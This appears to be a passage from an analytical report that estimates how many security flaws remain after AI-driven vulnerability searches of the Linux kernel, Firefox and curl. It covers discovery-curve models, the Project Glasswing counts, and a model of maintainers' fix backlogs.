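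A discovery curve for this system therefore requires searching the same code more than once. The only sign of repetition in the reported figures is that 1,169 exploits covered 948 flaws. The number of flaws with exactly one exploit is between 727, if the 221 extra exploits all belonged to different flaws, and 947, if they all belonged to the same one. The Good-Turing formula then gives a 62% to 81% chance that the next exploit uses a new flaw. The exploits were not random draws from one pool, however, so these percentages are not strong evidence against saturation. Agents working on separate targets will seldom report the same flaw, even if each has found everything in its own part of the code.

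OpenAI could get better evidence for about a tenth of the original price. It could pick 500 of the 5,034 targets at random and search them again, on the same version of the kernel and with no access to the first results. Each search should find about 95 flaws in those targets. About 90 of the second set will be repeats if the whole pool is 1,000 flaws, but only about 18 if it is 5,000. Since one model tends to find the same easy flaws, the real number of flaws left would probably be larger than the test's estimate, but the test could at least rule out a pool of 1,000.

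Money could also be spent on searching more of the kernel. The run found about 340 flaws per million lines in the code it searched, and at that density the 93% it skipped would contain about 12,600 more. The true number is probably far lower, because the scouts chose the places where an ordinary user could do the most harm. In most of the remaining code, such flaws should be rarer or impossible to reach.

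### The July run with a weaker model

OpenAI had run a similar search in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Radar Digital, that search found and exploited 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October search cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many, although developers had spent the three months in between fixing flaws.

The larger budget cannot explain this. In every growth model with a fixed searcher and a fixed detection rate for each flaw, the number of flaws found rises at most in proportion to effort, so the July system would have found no more than about 390 flaws with the October budget. If the number grew with the square root of effort, as it roughly did in Cantina's audits, the July system would have found about 255, and finding 948 would have cost around $17 million.

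If the two runs covered similar code and a dollar bought a similar amount of computing, something about the searcher must have changed. It is less clear whether the newer model was better at finding flaws or at exploiting them, because both totals count only flaws with a working exploit. OpenAI had written that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets without help. Anthropic described a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.6, which was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to write an exploit unaided, whereas its successor, Mythos Preview, often did.

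GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have found many of the same flaws in July but failed to exploit them. If so, its reachable pool, the flaws it could find with unlimited effort, might be nearly as large as the newer model's. Comparing the number of distinct flaws reproduced in each run would show how much of the improvement came from better searching.

### Mythos, Arizona State and the CVE graph

Other groups had already found many vulnerabilities in the kernel. The security blog WeLiveSecurity describes a 2026 Black Hat conference talk in which Yan Shoshitaishvili, a professor at Arizona State University, used as a benchmark a *Washington Post* report from June that Anthropic's Mythos had found 479. He and his undergraduate students had found only about 300 with older GPT models. They attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos, so they built similar workflows for three GPT models and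 found about 600. The count reached about 1,000 after they also trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

| Search | What the count includes | Reported cost | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, by June | Vulnerabilities | None | 479 |
| Arizona State, older GPT models | Vulnerabilities | None | About 300 |
| Arizona State, with workflows | Vulnerabilities | None | About 600 |
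| Arizona State, trained on known flaws | Vulnerabilities | None | About 1,000 |
| OpenAI, July | Distinct flaws with a root exploit | $513,690 | 166 |
| OpenAI, October | Distinct flaws with a root exploit | $1,213,430 | 948 |

The counts in the last column can't be used to rank the searches, because WeLiveSecurity gives no severity for the first four and does not say how much of the kernel each search covered. If those four include flaws of every kind, the fairer figure for October is the roughly 1,400 distinct flaws that OpenAI's agents probably reproduced. By that count, the October run found about three times as many flaws as Mythos and 40% more than Arizona State. The earlier searches have no reported cost, so their efficiency can't be compared with October's.

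Arizona State's results are more useful as evidence about the searcher. The students more than tripled their count without a new generation of models, so an analyst who had taken the first 300 as the limit for older GPT models would have greatly underestimated it. The students presumably also spent more on each new attempt, which may explain part of the increase.

Severity can also matter more than the total. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes several remotely exploitable kernel flaws that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found earlier in 2026. One such flaw can be more dangerous than many that require an account on the machine, even though each counts as one flaw in the total.

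Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, has published a graph of CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that kernel releases 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 each. The number rose to about 1,000 starting with release 7.0 and passed 1,500 in 7.2. AI tools found most of the flaws in recent releases. The vast majority are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

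This graph plots flaws against releases, and the effort behind each release has grown greatly, so it is not a discovery curve. Maintainers described receiving five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier, an increase of between 12 and 35 times. CVEs only tripled. Many of the new reports may be duplicates or trivial, or most CVEs may come from fixes that never passed through the same channel as the reports. In either case, the rising line does not show that the pool of flaws is large. If all 948 flaws OpenAI found received CVEs in a single release, one search lasting a few days would add the equivalent of 63% of the total for 7.2.

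The graph can also fall for reasons unrelated to searching. In 2026 maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and the whole ISDN subsystem (for an obsolete kind of telephone connection), which had contained dozens of CVEs. Deleting code also removes its undiscovered flaws.

### Had Mythos already found most of the severe flaws?

In June 2026, Timothée Chauvin, who has written about AI and software security with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Mythos Preview and earlier methods had probably found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they had reviewed. He concluded that no future model would find as many flaws in existing code as Mythos had. He called this his best guess and asked other security specialists for theirs.

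He had two main reasons. Nobody had looked for vulnerabilities in most of that code before, so the easy ones were still there for Mythos to find. He also thought that severe flaws are usually simple to spot once someone reads the right code, even if exploiting them is hard. If so, detection probabilities are high and fairly equal, and a single thorough search finds most of the flaws.

For the Linux kernel, the October run makes the estimate look much too high. If 948 severe flaws remained after June and made up the entire remaining 20 to 30%, then Mythos and earlier methods must have found between 2,200 and 3,800 in the same code. Mythos accounts for at most 479 of those. The eleven releases from 6.9 to 6.19 came with about 5,500 CVEs, but these cover the whole kernel, and most are minor.

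The percentage is less useful than it sounds because it depends on when the counting starts. Counting further back would eventually produce enough old flaws to reach 70%. Chauvin's forecast about future models does not have this problem. For Linux alone, the forecast is that no later model should find more than 479 flaws that were already in the code, but undiscovered, in June. For the forecast to hold, at least 469 of OpenAI's 948 flaws would have to be either rediscoveries or newer than June.

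Rediscovery could account for some of them. Mythos's finds may still have been waiting for a fix in October, and WeLiveSecurity reports that the Arizona State team found flaws faster than it could report them. But a flaw that the students found after June does not help Chauvin, since Mythos had missed it. The 299 flaws under public discussion in October do not help much either, unless people had known about them for four months. New code presumably accounts for some of the rest, though it would have to introduce a great many root-access flaws in a short time.

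The kernel may also be an unusual case. Chauvin made exceptions for a few kinds of flaw that are hard to see by reading code. These included use-after-free errors, where a program keeps using memory it has already freed, and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Kernels manage memory by hand and do many things at once, so they are prone to both. If most of the 948 are these kinds of flaw, his reasoning could still hold for simpler software.

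His estimate covered all the code that Mythos had reviewed, where it had found thousands of flaws, so the results from one codebase cannot refute it. The October run also hardly bears on the estimate if "severe" is defined more strictly to mean remotely exploitable, because all 948 flaws require local access.

The size of OpenAI's budget does not justify Chauvin's estimate, however. The estimate concerned the share of flaws already found, and any flaws that Mythos missed for lack of money were still in the kernel. This holds even if Mythos would have found the same flaws with another million dollars, and the newer model can therefore find nothing that Mythos couldn't.

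Anthropic and OpenAI could settle most of this by comparing their lists. For each of the 948 flaws, they would check whether it was among the 479 and use the kernel's public change history to find when it entered the code. An AI agent could now do much of the tracing that Ozment did by hand for OpenBSD.

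## Firefox: one codebase searched by successive models

Three language models from two companies searched the Firefox browser in 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed most of what each model found before the next model's results were reported. No other product has come as close to a repeated experiment with a newer model each time.

In the first search, a team at Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox's JavaScript engine and later on the rest of the browser. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic notes that those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* adds that the model found 90 other bugs. Some were the kind fuzzers also find, but others were logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

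Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Each agent looks for flaws in one target file and writes a test case that reproduces each one it finds. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the team started with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos once it had access. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found.

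The third model was the one OpenAI had already run on the Linux kernel. OpenAI announced it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model also showed 30 known flaws to be more serious than people had thought. Those 30 would raise a running count of high-severity flaws, but they are not new finds.

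| Searcher | Where the count appeared | Flaws | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Firefox 148, 24 February | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Firefox 150, 21 April | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's announcement, 5 November | At least 81 | 81 |

Mythos found twelve times as many flaws as Opus after Mozilla had removed the first 22, so the first search had missed most of Firefox's flaws. The ratio doesn't measure how much better Mythos is, because Mozilla built its pipeline between the two searches and reports no cost or token count for either model. The drop from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 is just as hard to interpret, because earlier searches may have left fewer flaws to find, or OpenAI may have searched less of the browser.

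Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. People outside the organisation reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla's own staff found another 111, split roughly evenly between bugs Mythos found that were fixed in other releases, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos therefore accounts for about 308 of April's fixes. By August, outside reports had increased. Mozilla (2026) listed 54 flaws individually in Firefox 154, and up to 49 of them came from outsiders, including five from Amy Burnett of OpenAI.

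### Security fixes per week

Mozilla publishes a list of security fixes with every Firefox release, but in 2026 it changed how often it releases and how it counts the fixes. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports a faster release cycle since September. Mozilla's index of advisories shows main releases two weeks apart in October and November, down from four or five, so each release now covers about half as much time.

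The change in counting matters more. Mozilla used to group memory-safety bugs (errors in how a program uses memory) found by its own staff under a shared CVE number, called a rollup. This made little difference to the count when staff found few such bugs. The GCVE database lists four in a rollup for Firefox 146, from late 2025. In Firefox 150, three rollups held 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042145* (2026) therefore lists 41 vulnerabilities, the three rollups plus 38 other bugs, although the release fixed 354. By October, Mozilla was issuing a separate advisory for every bug.

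Mozilla's monthly chart is the best series for the period up to March, and Willison's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) writes out its figures. Later counts have to come from individual releases. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026) lists 42 vulnerabilities for the 16 June release, but Secualive shows that one of these was a rollup linked to 50 bug reports, which brings the total to at least 91. Firefox 154 had four rollups of unknown size, and counting two bugs for each gives a minimum of 62. For the autumn, Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 167 fixes in Firefox 159, and 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) counts 99 in Firefox 160.

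| Period or release | CVE numbers | Flaws repaired | Weeks covered | Flaws per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 258 | 52 | 5 |
| January 2026 | – | 25 | 4.4 | 6 |
| February 2026 | – | 61 | 4 | 15 |
| March 2026 | – | 76 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Firefox 150, 21 April | 41 | 354 | 4 | 89 |
| Release of 16 June | 42 | At least 91 | 4 | At least 23 |
| Firefox 154, 18 August | 58 | At least 62 | 4 | At least 15 |
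| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 | 167 | 2 | 84 |
| Firefox 160, 10 November | 99 | 99 | 2 | 50 |

The corrected weekly rate of fixes fell slightly between April and late October, from 89 to 84, although CVE numbers alone would imply that fixes per release had quadrupled. The rate then fell to 50 in the next release. It averaged about 67 a week over Firefox 159 and 160, a quarter below April and 13 times the rate in 2025. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, because developers finish fixes in batches.

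The share of high-severity flaws hardly changed. It was 66% among the 271 flaws Mythos found in Firefox 150 and 65% among all flaws in Firefox 159.

The summer data are the least reliable in the series. If the true June count is close to the minimum, the rate fell by about three quarters after April and then almost tripled by the autumn. A search that was running out of flaws until new searchers joined would produce this pattern. But the June release may have contained other large rollups, and if it did, the rate did not dip this way.

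The table leaves out the small releases that Mozilla issues between the main ones, which adds some uncertainty and makes its autumn figures a little low. In April these releases contained about 69 fixes, while Firefox 160.0.1 had only two, according to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Mozilla Firefox* (2026).

A larger problem is that the series records when Mozilla fixed each flaw, which may be long after someone found it. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) includes bugs 2037979 and 2040905. Mozilla's bug tracker numbers reports in order of arrival, so both were reported before bug 2045572, which was already in the June rollup. They therefore waited at least 17 weeks for a published fix. If many others waited as long, some of the flaws fixed in autumn were found in spring, and the rate of discovery has fallen further than the table suggests.

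### Old flaws and new code

The series also mixes flaws that have been in Firefox for years with flaws in newly added features. Only the old flaws can show whether the search is depleting a fixed pool.

Mozilla published a sample of a dozen reports, which included one flaw that was 15 years old and another that was 20. It described the selection as somewhat arbitrary, so the sample is not a reliable basis for estimating what share of the other finds were old.

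Mozilla's older branches offer a more systematic test. An Extended Support Release (ESR) gets security fixes but few new features. If Mozilla repairs a flaw in one of these branches, the flaw was almost certainly in the code by the time the branch was released. ESR 115 dates from July 2023 and ESR 140 from June 2025. AhnLab's *Mozilla Product Security Update Advisory* groups the February fixes by affected branch. Some flaws affected both branches and Firefox 148, at least six affected only ESR 140 and Firefox 148, and at least six had fixes in Firefox 148 alone.

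The August advisory shows that the bugs in that last group are not necessarily new. One of its rollups covers bugs "present in Firefox 153" that Mozilla fixed only in Firefox 154. ESR 153.0 has almost exactly the same code as Firefox 153, so it presumably had those bugs too, and Mozilla chose not to carry the fixes over. (Mozilla rated that rollup moderate and the other three high.) Matching fixes across branches therefore gives only a minimum number of old flaws.

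Under the old counting, dating individual bugs inside a rollup by this method required opening each report, which is no longer necessary. Mozilla also released ESR 153.6 and ESR 115.44 on 27 October. Matching their CVE numbers against the 167 in Firefox 159 would show the minimum number that were already present in July 2026 and in July 2023.

Until someone does this, the size of the autumn counts is the best clue. If all of those flaws were new, developers would have had to add about 290 a month, whereas the overlap estimate for V8 implied about 17. Firefox as a whole should gain more flaws than V8, which is only one component of a browser, but a rate 17 times as high seems unlikely. Many of the flaws repaired in the autumn were probably in the code when Mythos searched it in the spring.

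### Mozilla's case that the defects are finite

In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. In its account, attackers used to have an advantage because automated tools missed many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code, and an attacker could spend months of expert work finding just one. That advantage disappears if machines can cheaply find everything that people can, and Mozilla had seen no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos could not.

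Mozilla doubts that a stronger model would find kinds of flaw that no human has thought of. It argues that an elite researcher could have found every bug that Mythos had reported, and that software like Firefox has a modular design so that people can reason about it, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that this could change if AI writes more of the code and it becomes too complex for people to understand.

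Any fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so the important claim is that defenders can find nearly all of them. The argument moves too quickly from kinds of flaws to individual flaws, because a searcher may be able to find every kind and still have a low chance of finding most of the individual flaws.

GPT-6 Cyber's results fit this distinction. Burnett at OpenAI reported at least six high-severity flaws in Firefox 158, all of familiar types such as integer overflows and boundary-checking errors, so Mozilla may well be right that newer models will not discover new categories of flaw. But OpenAI's 81 flaws were still unknown after months of searching by Mozilla's pipeline and a growing number of outsiders. Unless most of them were in new code, Mythos had either missed them or not yet searched the right files. The gap between people and machines may be closing, but one company's model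 can still find flaws that another's has not found.

The weekly series gives little support so far for Mozilla's optimism. If defenders had found nearly all the flaws, fixes would have fallen to about the rate at which developers add new ones, and 67 a week is probably well above that. But the series covers only seven months, and Mozilla wrote in May that it still had flaws to find. Mozilla also planned to scan patches as they entered the codebase. Flaws caught before release should never appear in the public counts, so this scanning would lower the series even if just as many old flaws remained.

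### A forecast made in May 2026

Firefox 159 and 160 together covered four weeks and had 266 fixes. A forecast made in January 2026 would naturally have been five fixes a week, or 20 in any four-week period, because Mozilla's monthly counts for 2025 show no significant trend (the Laplace statistic is about −0.8).

By May the analyst would have known that this forecast was useless, but would have struggled to replace it. The Goel-Okumoto curve assumes that discoveries slow down over time, but the counts from January to April accelerated. The average fix came three months into the four-month period, a month after the midpoint. Fitting the curve to data like these gives no finite estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities. An S-shaped curve could fit the acceleration, but its estimate of the total would be little more than a guess, as it was for Windows XP.

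The analyst could instead treat April as the first month of a new search by Mythos. The rate of decline can't be estimated from a single month, so the analyst has to assume what share of its reachable pool Mythos had already found. The table gives forecasts for four such shares. Each forecast assumes that Mythos accounts for 308 finds in April, that Mozilla searches equally hard every month and repairs flaws immediately, and that everyone else continues to find 27 a week, or 107 in four weeks.

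| Share of Mythos's pool found by the end of April | Size of that pool | Mythos finds, 13 October to 10 November | All finds in those four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 411 | 0 | 107 |
| 50% | 616 | 3 | 110 |
| 25% | 1,232 | 45 | 152 |
| 10% | 3,080 | 145 | 252 |

The 75% row matches Chauvin's estimate for severe flaws in the code that Mythos had reviewed. At that figure, Mythos would have found nothing more by October, and the total would have been well under half of the actual 266. Square-root growth, as in Cantina's audits, would have given about 161. Only the assumption that Mythos had barely begun gives a total close to 266.

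The bottom row could still be wrong. Suppose the analyst refits the curve in November without knowing that OpenAI has joined the search. Subtracting the 107 finds expected from others leaves 159 for Mythos, which requires a pool of about 3,500. If all 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found were among the fixes in Firefox 159 and 160, removing them leaves 78 for Mythos and lowers the estimated pool to about 1,700.

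Adding one new searcher can therefore double the estimate of how many flaws an older searcher could find, even though the older searcher hasn't changed. The formula has no term for new searchers, so when a new model keeps the rate of finds high, the curve can fit the data only if the estimated pool of flaws is huge and mostly unfound. As with Windows, the estimate would be too low if searchers moved on to other software.

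Fitting a separate curve for each searcher would avoid this, but the public record is not detailed enough. Mozilla's advisories name outside reporters, but the new entries for internal finds in Firefox 158 credit only "Mozilla", so they don't show whether Mythos, another model or a fuzzer found each flaw. If each entry included the searcher's name and the report date, an analyst could fit one curve per model, but would still need Mozilla's records of how much it had searched.

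## Project Glasswing and curl: when finding outruns fixing

Growth models treat a flaw as fixed as soon as someone finds it. In 2026, AI systems reported flaws to open-source projects several times faster than maintainers fixed them, so the backlog of known but unfixed flaws became worth forecasting separately.

A company can respond by moving staff. For example, the share of Firefox engineering time spent on security fixes rose from about 10% to 27%. Many open-source projects have nobody to move, because their maintainers are volunteers who already do the work on evenings and weekends.

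### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and keeps a public count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). The count starts with candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates and write reports on the real ones. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

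| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The two columns don't match perfectly. Anthropic counted only Mythos Preview's findings in May, and the November figures include other Claude models.

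Patching is much slower than review, since the firms review about 190 candidates a week while maintainers patch about 23 flaws. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, which is true of reporting, because at least 28,000 candidates have gone neither to a firm nor to a maintainer. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The 4,458 figure overstates the backlog, because maintainers will decide that some of these reports need no fix, and they had little time to act on the latest ones.

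The patching rate has hardly changed. Anthropic's count stood at 421 after its 26 August update, an average of 24 patches a week since May, and then grew by 21 a week until November. Between May and November, the number of projects receiving reports rose from 281 (Openwall, 2026) to 680. Maintainers already working at full capacity would produce a steady rate like this, though delays in patching the newest reports could also contribute. A growth model fitted to the patches would show no sign that the pool of flaws was shrinking, but the steady rate may only reflect how fast maintainers work.

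The most widely quoted figures come from the security company VulnCheck. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings around the start of September. Out of 26,153 candidates, he counted 2,096 that maintainers had received but not demonstrably fixed, and 202 that Anthropic had marked as fixed. Those 202 were 0.8% of all candidates, but most candidates had never reached a maintainer. They were about 9% of the flaws that had, and the equivalent figure from Anthropic's November count is 12%.

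Garrity could not reconcile his count of 202 with the 421 patches Anthropic reported at the time. Delay may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic normally withholds details until about 45 days after a patch. It would not explain why one of Anthropic's lists had 70 CVEs and another had 82. Garrity suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already found the low number of patches fishy.

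Duplicates are another problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because many reports turned out to repeat Anthropic's other findings. Maintainers had evidently received some flaws twice.

Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took about two weeks on average to patch. *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026) reports that maintainers had by then patched 75 of an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The average presumably covers only those 75. The other 455 were still unpatched and are bound to include the slow cases, so the true average must be longer.

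While a report waits, other people can find the same flaw. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes an earlier case in which the company AISLE supplied a fix for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report arrived.

### curl: real bugs, few vulnerabilities

The curl project is one example of how maintainers handle such reports. It maintains a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with about 176,000 lines of C and an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about its security work in detail. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, he explains that the project has assessed low- and medium-severity reports in public since 26 October, partly so that outsiders can share the work.

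AI tools had already searched curl before Mythos did. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reported that two of them, ZeroPath and Aisle, had produced 809 possible issues, about 15% of them real. He believed most of the easy fixes were done and returns were diminishing. By mid-November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in its history up to May. As in OpenBSD, other searchers went on to find many more.

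Mythos searched curl in May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes. He acknowledged that those tools had started with more and easier bugs to find, which biases the comparison against Mythos.

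Still, Mythos missed many vulnerabilities. The one it found was among 18 that curl fixed in its June release, a record for the project. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* rates four of them medium and the rest low. Mythos also found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, according to its report. In September Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, found a memory-safety flaw in curl that Stenberg called one of the worst in a long time. Mythos missed that flaw too if it was already in the code in May.

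By May curl was receiving more than one security report a day. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's estimate that this was twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. About 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), so the team assessed six or seven reports for each one it confirmed.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessing a report takes hours to days, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Well-written reports take longer to assess because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Duplicates add to the work because several people run the same tools on the same code.

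In November the OSS Scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the 45 reports were vulnerabilities, but 41 of them, or 91%, described a real problem. That is close to the 94% of reviewed Glasswing findings that outside firms had confirmed as valid. The firms also count findings that a maintainer may later decline to fix because the code is unreachable or the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. The 11% and the 94% can therefore both be accurate, but the 94% is not the share of candidates that maintainers would call vulnerabilities. Firms and maintainers also disagree with Claude about severity. In Garrity's data, Claude rated 91.5% of findings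 high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

curl had also raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability shortly before these verdicts, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs would have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. And it had refused all vulnerability reports in July to give the maintainers a rest. On a monthly chart of reports, July would look like saturation and August like a sudden rush of new flaws, even if people had searched at a steady pace throughout.

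### A pool that refills and a limit on fixing

Stenberg writes that "the backlog just grows" if a team doesn't handle reports about as fast as they arrive. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this. It keeps the Goel-Okumoto assumption that people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered, and adds that new code keeps introducing flaws and that maintainers can fix only a limited number at a time.

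Let U be the number of undiscovered flaws, η the number of new flaws a month, b the share of undiscovered flaws found each month before AI, and k the factor by which AI speeds up discovery. In simplified form,

dU/dt = η − kbU.

Everything found goes into the backlog B. Maintainers can fix at most μ flaws a month, so while there is a backlog,

dB/dt = kbU − μ.

(Faghani also allows for false reports and for flaws that disappear when somebody deletes or rewrites old code.)

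Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Developers add 20 a month and people find 20 a month, so b is 2%. Maintainers could fix 40 a month, and therefore have no backlog. Then AI makes discovery ten times as fast. People now find 20% of the undiscovered flaws each month, and the equations give

U = 100 + 900·exp(−0.2t)

B = 900(1 − exp(−0.2t)) − 20t.

| Month | Undiscovered | Found per month | Backlog | All unfixed flaws |
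|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 431 | 86 | 469 | 900 |
| 11 | 200 | 40 | 580 | 780 |
| 20 | 116 | 23 | 484 | 600 |
| 30 | 102 | 20 | 298 | 400 |
| 45 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The backlog peaks at about 580 flaws in month 11, when discoveries have fallen to the 40 a month that maintainers can handle. It clears around month 45. If maintainers fix flaws in the order they arrive, one found at the peak waits more than 14 months for its fix.

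The last column falls by 20 a month because maintainers fix 40 flaws and developers add 20. The speed of discovery doesn't affect this rate as long as there is a backlog. AI helps here only because maintainers were previously using only half their capacity. If they could fix just 20 a month, the program would always have 1,000 unfixed flaws, and faster discovery would only move 900 of them from the undiscovered pool to a permanent backlog.

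Fixes stay at 40 a month for all 45 months, although discoveries drop by 80% in the first 11. A growth model fitted to the dates of fixes would therefore miss the depletion. The same could be happening in the Glasswing patch count and, to some extent, in Firefox's weekly fixes.

In this example, any speed-up above a factor of two starts a backlog, because the first month's discoveries then exceed 40. Whether the backlog eventually clears depends only on whether maintainers can fix flaws faster than developers add them. If AI coding tools raised the number of new flaws to 45 a month, the backlog would never clear.

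The example assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which the evidence from fuzzing and AI searches contradicts. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the initial rush of discoveries would slow sooner, but discoveries would continue for longer. The example also assumes that fixing capacity stays constant. Mozilla raised its capacity by reassigning engineers, but a volunteer project may lose capacity under pressure. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he might soon have to reduce his hours.

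Faghani simulated 260 connected computer systems with invented parameters rather than fitting his model to a real project. He compared doubling the capacity to fix flaws with segmentation, which limits how far an intruder can move from one system to the next. He writes in his abstract that segmentation can help more than faster fixing in networks with a few highly connected hubs. But in his simulation of such a network with discovery eight times as fast, doubling fixing capacity helped more. The final risk score was 0.66 with doubled capacity and 0.83 with segmentation.

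### The cost of an accepted fix

The cost of finding flaws is a poor guide to the cost of making software safer. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. It divides the cost of a search campaign into five parts: generating candidate reports, checking them, showing what harm each flaw could do, preparing a patch with tests, and the maintainers' work of reviewing and releasing it. AI has made generating reports very cheap and some of the other parts cheaper, but it has not given projects more maintainers.

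Pesoli and colleagues apply this to Claude Opus 4.6's search of Firefox, which led to 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. If an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs $5,600 to $56,000, or up to about $2,500 for each accepted vulnerability. They suppose that the search itself cost between $5,000 and $20,000.

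They describe the 22 out of 112 as a measure of precision, which makes the other 90 reports look like wasted effort. But Mozilla credited the same model with 90 ordinary bugs, so those reports were probably real and worth fixing, much like the 36 in curl.

Stenberg's slides include a more extreme example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in staff time, about 400 times as much as the scan. That estimate assumes that somebody reads every finding. A team could pay far less by reading only the most serious ones or having a second AI system filter the list.

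Pesoli and colleagues propose judging AI searches of open-source software by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. For a project with a backlog, this is a better measure than the marginal cost of discovery. Once maintainers are fully occupied, finding another flaw either lengthens the queue or, if the flaw is serious enough, delays another repair, without increasing the number of fixes. Bobukh's stopping rule for fuzzing included a fixed cost for handling each bug. With a full queue, that cost would also have to include the delay to every fix behind it.

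They also want whoever runs the search to pay for checking findings and preparing patches. Anthropic pays outside firms to check its findings, but by November 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers.

### Patches written by AI

AI could also shorten the queue by writing the fixes, but the evidence from curl is mixed. Several of the OSS Scanner's 45 reports came with a suggested patch, and Stenberg says some were almost exactly what the project needed. More often, somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix by hand. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

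Stenberg does not count how many patches the team could use unchanged, so his account gives no success rate. The Linux results don't give one either. Developers had merged fixes for only 61 of OpenAI's 948 flaws after ten days, but a correct patch can wait weeks for a reviewer, and some of the merged fixes may have been other people's work.

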